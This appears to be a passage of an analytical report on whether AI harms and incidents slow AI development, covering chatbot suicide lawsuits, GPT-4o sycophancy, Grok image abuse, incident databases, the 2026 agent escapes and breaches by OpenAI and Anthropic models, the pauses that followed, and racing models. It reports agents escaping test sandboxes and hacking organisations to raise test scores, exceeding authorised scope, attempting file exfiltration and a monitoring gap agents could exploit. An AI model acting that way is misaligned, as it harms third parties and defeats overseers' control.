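The slow responses in the table partly reflect how long the harms took to become public. Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October, and the company announced its first changes the same day. Adam Raine, of California, died in April 2025, and OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after his parents sued over his death. A family may need months to find the conversations and a lawyer, and until then the developer may not know about the harm.

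Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors was the most drastic of these changes. The company stopped offering its main product to a group that it said made up less than 10% of its users. By then it faced pressure from government as well as lawsuits. The US Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from several chatbot companies in September 2025, and the day before Character.AI announced its decision, two senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The company also mentioned questions from regulators. This makes the decision a borderline case, because the company may have acted partly to preempt regulation.

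The lawsuits have so far produced settlements but no verdict to guide other developers. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including product liability claims. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The Raines' case against OpenAI had not reached a jury by early 2026. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that their son broke its terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

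None of this visibly slowed the development of new models. Character.AI had decided in August 2024, before Garcia sued, to rely more on models built by other companies, so it had little model development for the lawsuit to slow. OpenAI released Sora, an app for making AI videos, the day after it introduced parental controls, and GPT-5.1, an update to its main model, about six weeks later. There is no sign that OpenAI did more than add safety features alongside its existing plans, though it might have released both products sooner without the lawsuits.

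Users did not leave in large numbers either. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when the Raines sued, and 800 million in October. According to press reports, Character.AI had around 20 million users both when Garcia sued and a year later. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the publicity, but its gain of 100 million users in two months makes a large loss of customers unlikely. Most adults who use a chatbot for work or homework probably don't think a teenager's death means they are in danger themselves, so they would discount the product only slightly for its risk.

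### When customers prefer the harmful product

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them excessively, sometimes endorsing plainly bad ideas. Users complained and posted examples, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the update. It could act quickly because the previous version still worked and the fault was easy to see.

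According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but a sample of users in trials appeared to like it, and the company released it. OpenAI later promised to treat similar behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, which could delay a release by the time needed to test for them.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested losing the older model's warmth that OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. Plaintiffs in the suicide lawsuits say the same model encouraged dependence. OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Customers had pressed OpenAI to keep a product that other people were suing over. The theory that buyers punish unsafe products assumes that they dislike whatever makes the product unsafe. A user who enjoys constant agreement may be willing to pay more for it,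 at least until it causes harm the user notices.

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. The people harmed were mostly third parties rather than the users making the requests. On 9 January xAI restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned the abuse into a paid service. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January xAI announced a block on such edits of real people.

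xAI first restricted the feature after public anger but before most of the official action, and restricted it more strongly after that action. Investors showed little concern. On 6 January, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The company kept offering the product and released a test version of its next model in February.

### How often companies abandon a system

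Like the famous accidents of earlier technologies, these cases can't show how companies usually respond. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for abandoned systems in AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, each with a field describing how the company or agency responded. They searched this field for 13 words, such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and read about each of the 143 matches. They counted 91 as abandoned systems and removed the other 52, either because the case did not really involve an AI system or because nobody had abandoned the system (for example, its owner had updated it and put it back into use).

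Of those 91 systems, 77, or 85%, were already in use when their owners gave them up. It would be easy to misread this as meaning that 85% of incidents end with the company withdrawing the system. But Chappidi and Singh started with abandoned systems and asked when the abandonment happened. As a share of all the entries, the figure is far smaller:

- 77 ÷ 91 = 85% of abandoned systems were already in use.
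- 77 ÷ 2,109 = 3.7% of all entries led to the abandonment of a system already in use.

The 3.7% figure is a rough estimate. It is too low if editors did not update an entry when a company quietly withdrew a system a year later, or if they described the withdrawal in words the search missed. Some entries also concern deepfakes made with unidentified software, where there was no obvious system to withdraw. But the estimate could be too high because the database covers publicized incidents, and companies are probably more likely to abandon a system after a public scandal than after a failure nobody reported. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be close to 85%.

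Another reason for the high share of systems already in use is that Chappidi and Singh drew on news coverage, and journalists rarely hear about projects that companies drop before release. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, many of which had ended before release. Respondents mostly blamed technical difficulties, lack of resources and changing priorities within the organisation. In the database, by contrast, ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases, and criticism from the public, campaigners or journalists contributed to about half. The survey is far too small to measure how common each reason is, but it suggests that many AI projects stop for ordinary business reasons unrelated to accidents.

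Chappidi and Singh excluded Uber's suspension of testing in Tempe because the company carried on in Pittsburgh. They found many similar cases. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis and kept the rest of the product. Malta dropped a video surveillance programme but appointed a new board to oversee it years later. A study that counted only permanent abandonment would miss delays like Uber's, which are the effect we would expect if incidents slow development. Their figures are therefore a better measure of how often incidents end a system than of how often they slow one down.

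### How often companies respond at all

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined companies' public responses in another collection, the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports in March 2025. Since 2023 its editors had been marking reports that contained a response from the company responsible, hoping that companies would disclose details of their failures, as some already do in cybersecurity. They had marked 163 reports, covering 48 of the incidents (5%).

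Richards and colleagues found that only five of these reports were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative. The others mostly recorded what victims, parents or legislators had said, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist, which often blamed someone else. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages on Twitter within 24 hours of its release in 2016, and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to learn from what had happened but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

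Richards and colleagues also report that responses were no more common when the company responsible was known. Incidents in which one company had both built and run the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. The claim depends on companies reacting once someone has traced a harm to them, but this comparison mostly measures how much public reaction an incident provoked, because nearly all the marked responses came from other people or were indirect. The gap could also easily be chance, since 33% of the 48 incidents with responses is about 16, and 45% would be about 22.

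Richards and colleagues also found that a company's response may depend on whom it harmed. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, users were harmed by a company that had both built and run the system. The authorities had held the company to account under existing law in three of the seven. In the others, the company mostly did no more than issue a statement or temporarily switch off a feature. When Microsoft harmed another organisation, however, it opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and a handful of cases cannot support a much stronger claim. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if developers respond to the trouble an incident causes them, since an organisation can usually cause more trouble than a single user.

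A company can also change its plans or products without announcing it. Uber rewrote its braking software within months of the Tempe crash, and outsiders learned much of the detail from federal investigators who had access to the company's records. No comparable investigator publishes a report when a chatbot harms someone, so if a developer quietly held back a model for a month afterwards, neither database would be likely to record it.

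## Did the AI agent incidents of 2026 slow the leading laboratories?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, and both companies stopped some of their work. Their responses are better evidence about AI *development* than anything that followed the driverless car and chatbot cases, because OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and customers and courts may have had little influence on them.

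### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents were trying to score higher on the test. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

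Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026) cites a complaint California later filed, which describes about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to detect the attack itself.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. In October, for example, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload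 a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. Five days later, the company disclosed that it was also reviewing how its agents had behaved on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* describes two cases. In one, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. In the other, agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education but gathered only public information. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by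 its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Most of these incidents happened while developers were training or testing models, not while customers were using them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that the two settings differ, since a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how developers respond to incidents in general than of whether buyers punish a faulty product. Most victims were also strangers to the developer, and theory predicts the least market pressure in such cases.

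### What stopped, and for how long

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns patterns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pauses affected different parts of this work:

| What stopped | Start | End | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research use of its leading models where they could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | In stages; many jobs had not resumed by 18 August | The incident |
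| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | July, exact date undisclosed | After two weeks | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Undisclosed | 28 August | Gathering more evidence of safe behaviour |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL | Undisclosed | RL resumed after several weeks | Improving alignment and security |
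| OpenAI: RL and internal use of its leading models | 20 September | 1 October | Strengthening containment after the September incident |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest | Protecting the model from theft and improving alignment |

OpenAI announced its summer slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date OpenAI's largest run restarted. On 31 August, Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

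The start of the two-week pause is uncertain. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began or when it would end. The Los Angeles Times story dates the first halt to July, and by the end of that month Altman had said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training.

The date matters because OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. These were the attack and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The evidence about Astra came from testing rather than an incident, so it might have slowed OpenAI even if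 the agents had never reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI did not formally conclude that Astra might be at this level until 7 August. If the pause began in July, the attack was probably the main reason it started, though the evidence about Astra may have been the bigger reason the largest run stayed on hold.

The cause of the September pause is clearer, because the pause began on the day OpenAI's research model gained internet access, 20 September. That date comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*, which quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Some news reports linked the pause to the incidents on government websites because OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing them, but the pause had begun five days before the announcement. Before resuming, OpenAI had other agents try to break out of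 its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

### Models held back after tests

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI discovered this in its own tests, so the decision is not direct evidence that incidents slow AI development. But there may be an indirect link. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack in July, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. If GPT-6.1 failed a similar test, the attack contributed to the delay.

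The delay may not have been long. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If this model in effect replaced GPT-6.1, customers received it two and a half to seven weeks later than they would have received GPT-6.1.

Anthropic held back a model for longer, before any of these incidents became public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's statement that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its competitors. In April, Anthropic had revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A developer can thus delay a release for months because of what it learns in testing, even without an accident.

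### How much time the pauses cost

A two-week pause can delay a model by less than two weeks. Suppose a model needs ten more weeks of training and then one week of safety testing. If the developer does the safety testing during the pause, the model arrives only one week late. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products while its largest runs were on hold.

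The delay can also last longer than the pause. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs involving Astra could not restart until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, work that used to take 100 units of computing now takes 120, so the company can do one sixth less of it, equivalent to losing two months of computing for that work each year. The effect on overall progress is probably much smaller, because only some work needs monitoring and OpenAI can buy more chips, but it will last as long as the monitoring does.

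The laboratories kept releasing new models, with no obvious gap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing that it had slowed down. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips. Much of that work probably took place before July, so the release date is weak evidence about the effect on models at an earlier stage of development. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of customers in early November, five weeks after training resumed. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. All of these models might have come out sooner without the incidents.

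Capability indexes cannot settle the question. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, two weeks are worth

15 × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.6 points

and 11 days are worth a little under 0.5. Epoch's scores can shift by about a point when it re-estimates them for a new edition, so the index cannot show whether either pause mattered. The best score also rises in jumps, when a new model beats the previous record, so one unusually good model could hide a delay of several weeks.

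Development may still have accelerated overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. A company that worked at twice last year's speed but stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. The pause would have slowed the company, but someone comparing its progress from year to year would not notice.

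### Repairs

OpenAI also changed how its models behave. In its new test, GPT-5.6 Sol without the released product's safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. If the result carries over to real work, this change improved safety much more than a two-week delay alone could. But OpenAI designed the test and reported the result. A model might also learn to behave well in situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident without becoming more trustworthy in others. Passing the test evidently did not show that later versions would be safe, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 within a month of releasing Astra.

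Some of the repairs contributed to new products. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the July attack. The model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, and OpenAI sells it to security professionals. As with CT scanners after the radiation scare, accidents seem to have increased investment in safety-related technology, though this safety product is also a more capable cyberattack tool.

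### The developers' own alarm

OpenAI probably paused work more because it feared losing control of its models than because of any outside pressure. It stopped the internal work in which agents might escape again but kept working on customer products. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". These statements are weak evidence on their own, because executives have an interest in sounding responsible.

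The September pause is better evidence because the incident seems to have harmed nobody, so customers had little reason to leave and there were no obvious damages to claim. OpenAI still stopped RL and internal use of its leading models for 11 days. The incident mattered because it suggested that the summer's repairs were not good enough. In the release condition given at the start, it barely changed L, the developer's loss from an accident, but it raised Δp, the amount by which more safety work would reduce the chance of an accident.

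This alarm could also include fear of bad publicity or lawsuits after a worse escape. That fear is hard to separate from fear of losing control, because managers who expect to lose control of a system will also expect to be blamed or sued for the consequences.

### Customers and recruits

There is little sign that customers punished OpenAI. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported annualised revenue of more than $40 billion in mid-August. On 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios) put the figure at nearly $70 billion. The second figure came from unnamed sources, and the reports may have measured revenue differently, since an increase of up to 75% in less than seven weeks is very large. Revenue might also have grown faster without the attack. But on either figure, OpenAI does not appear to have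 been losing customers in large numbers, and no major customer appears to have publicly left over the incident.

Companies also compete for staff, who can choose to work elsewhere if an employer is careless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He claims that rivals almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. If he is right, a developer could lose talented researchers after an incident even if its sales keep growing. However, he gives no figures, and Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

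In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They said intense competition made it impossible for one company to slow down alone. The petition probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, but the employees were not rebelling against management, since Altman said OpenAI had helped to write it. The request for government action suggests that the signatories did not expect incidents alone to slow the industry.

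### Legal exposure

Lawsuits came too late to have started the summer pause directly. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to keep evidence about the attack. Altman had spoken of a pause before then. However, OpenAI's lawyers could see that legal trouble was likely before any letter arrived.

Compensating the victims would probably not have worried OpenAI much. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 people at Hugging Face spent two weeks on the clean-up, at a cost of $10,000 per person per week. The total would be $400,000, which is about five minutes of revenue for OpenAI at $40 billion a year. A court could award more for other losses, but a large claim would be hard to justify because the attack did so little lasting damage.

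California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a broader claim on 16 November when he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. His office says the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents and that OpenAI admits losing control of its agents at least that many times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that California was singling it out for something every major laboratory had found.

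The lawsuit is a borderline case in the terms used here. Public nuisance belongs to general tort law, and California is not asking OpenAI to obtain a licence. But a state government brought the case, so victims are not disciplining the company by themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the day after California sued, so the suit had no visible effect on the release schedule in its first days. If the state wins, developers could still come to expect future incidents to cost them more.

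### Political pressure

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that agents could pursue a goal together in ways nobody had asked for. He accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was treating the attack as what this report calls a warning shot. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democracies, and then an international effort.

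Others objected for different reasons. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and said Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example supports the idea that a company can slow down without an agreement among companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but argued that Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, should not set the pace.

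Politicians put more pressure on the companies as the year went on. About a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the leading developers to stop building new models, though OpenAI's two-week pause had probably already begun. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that members of both parties called for action, and that the companies most feared a bipartisan rush to slow or stop AI before the election. This pressure came less than two weeks before OpenAI's second pause, so it may have made the company more willing to stop.

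President Donald Trump gave the companies less reason to fear a federal crackdown. After agreeing with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers, he said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". His statement came a few days after OpenAI's second pause began, so it is not evidence of whether the company would have paused without any prospect of regulation. State governments were also investigating OpenAI by then, and Trump's statement did not remove that threat.

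### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". By his account, then, the longest pause in the table was not caused by an incident at Anthropic.

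Although the Hugging Face attack happened at another company, it may still have persuaded Anthropic to adopt the higher standard that caused the delay, much as the crash in Tempe led Toyota to suspend its own tests. In September, Amodei had written that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. It is impossible to say how much of the six-week delay the attack explains, because Amodei was worried about the speed of AI development for other reasons too.

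Anthropic had by then gone public, raising $81 billion in November in the largest share offering on record. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, which is too short a period to estimate a normal return. According to Tech Trenches, index funds also had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Investors already knew much of the news, since Anthropic's October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month. At most, the rise suggests that they did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

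### What outsiders could check

Most of what is publicly known about the pauses comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, but its author believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training. If so, the pause would have delayed Anthropic's work very little. Another commenter thought someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public.

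OpenAI let outsiders look more closely at its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. In October they reported several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The evaluators assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not show how safe it was when training resumed in October.

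METR and Redwood published only a broad summary of a 61-page report, and OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information. A commenter on METR's earlier investigation of the July attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that the work was not independent because OpenAI could remove text and withdraw future access. Both companies have agreed to host evaluators. Amodei's proposal would give the evaluators access similar to an employee's, which might let them confirm when a training run stopped and restarted.

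## Does competition cancel the effect?

After an accident, a developer with a rival may keep going when it would have slowed down without one. Under the release condition given at the start, waiting is worthwhile only if it is expected to prevent a loss greater than C, the profit the developer gives up by waiting. Competition raises C because customers and investors can go to the rival in the meantime, and it makes C depend on what the rival does.

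### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to pause or continue. These invented figures show what one of them gets:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 2 | −3 |
| Company continues | 4 | 0 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by continuing and 2 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 0 by continuing and −3 by pausing. Continuing is therefore best whatever the rival does. Both companies continue and get 0, although each would get 2 if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the AI laboratories' position after the Hugging Face attack.

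Now suppose that incidents have taught both companies to expect a penalty of X if they continue, from lost customers, lawsuits and so on. Continuing is then worth 4 − X if the rival pauses and −X if it doesn't. There are three cases:

- If X is below 2, continuing is still best whatever the rival does.
- If X is between 2 and 3, each company does best by copying the other. Both pausing and both continuing are stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone.
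- If X is above 3, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

If a developer without a rival would lose only 1 by pausing, a penalty of 1.5 would be enough to make it pause, but in the race it would carry on despite that penalty. Competition makes incidents less effective here, but a large enough penalty would still make the developer pause.

In the middle case, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 2q − 3(1 − q), continuing is worth 4q − X, and so pausing is better if

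q > 3 − X

With a penalty of 2.5, a company pauses if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause too. With a penalty of 2.9, a 10% chance is enough. An incident that adds little to the penalty can therefore still slow both companies by convincing each that the other is alarmed. Outside evaluators who could confirm that a rival had really stopped training would also help by making each company more confident that the other will pause.

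The penalty may not be the same for both companies. If an accident raises it to 3.5 for the company responsible and leaves it at zero for the rival, the first company pauses and the second takes the market. This is roughly how Waymo replaced Cruise in San Francisco. A pause in the game is also all or nothing, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted 11 days and two weeks, and a company can probably stop alone for that long without losing its place.

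### How a lead affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers give up to finish first. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, "enmity", is how much the team minds losing.

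Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ ÷ e

The leader's safety level can be at most its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ ÷ e). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the maximum is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams or enmity can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can letting the teams know more about each other's capabilities.

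Their model contains no incidents, but it suggests that an incident could have two opposite effects. An incident that frightens both teams makes them mind a disaster more, relative to losing. If they come to value a disaster at −1 instead of 0, the leader can double its safety level, to 0.6 in the example. But if the incident stops only the leader, that company may have to be less careful when it starts again. If its lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety level can then be only 0.1.

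Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable for a company that expects its competitors to continue, but it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model for several months in 2026 fits the policy, since Amodei believed the company was several months ahead.

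Pausing also costs more when a company has already committed its money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years. If the company has to pay whether or not it trains a new model, a pause saves it little, although it can use some of the chips to serve customers instead.

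Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but that cooperation is possible under the right conditions. They list five such conditions, each corresponding to a number in the game. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (a higher q), gain more from cooperating together (the 2), lose less by cooperating alone (the −3), gain less by exploiting a cooperative rival (the 4), and suffer more if nobody cooperates (the 0). An incident penalty changes the last two. Developers could change the other three themselves, for example by sharing safety research or letting outsiders check what they do.

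### Moving too fast without a race

A company can also move too fast when it has no rivals. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI when nobody knows whether it will prove disastrous. Each sector has a single firm, which can adopt the technology at any time but may be unable to give it up after a disaster. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, people initially believe there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, they put the chance at about 8%.

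The firm weighs the extra output from adopting now against the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology, but it counts only the damage it would bear itself, not the damage to the rest of society. Suppose a disaster would do damage worth four times the sector's output, and the firm would bear half of it. With the lower of the two growth rates that Acemoglu and Lensman try for the new technology, their formula implies that society should wait about 40 years to adopt it, while the firm would wait only about 29. Both figures depend on guesses about growth and risk, so the gap between them matters more than either number.

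If the firm had to bear all the damage, it would wait the full 40 years. Excessive speed in this model therefore depends mainly on the assumption that companies don't bear all the damage they cause. Adoption can also happen in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, in which case the platforms would adopt AI early.

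Making companies pay for all the harm may still not be enough. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxes on harm don't produce the best outcome when people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. A developer who is sure that its system is harmless doesn't expect to pay the tax, so the tax does little to slow it. The paper proposes letting a regulator require a limited trial and use the results to decide whether to allow a full release.

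Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger over time, however little it uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the opposite assumption, that learning depends on use, can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. Using it for one period is worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it.

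But if harms show up only through use, adopting AI fully in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it. If it isn't, which has a 60% chance, society gains 1 in the second period, worth perhaps 0.9 today. The total is

−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.34

Adopting AI quickly is worthwhile as long as adoption can be reversed, because it reveals accidents while there is still time to respond. Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn.

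Gans models a planner, not companies, so he doesn't show that companies choose the right speed. A race also weakens his argument for going fast, because a company that discovers its product is harmful may keep selling it if its rivals are selling something similar. Developers also don't need to release a system to learn about dangers they can discover beforehand, and most of the agent incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

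Private adoption might also be too slow, because if everyone can learn from the first user's accidents, each has an incentive to let somebody else go first. Gans makes this point about countries, but it could apply to hospitals or banks deciding whether to use AI agents. This incentive probably has less influence on the leading developers, which seem much more worried about being late.

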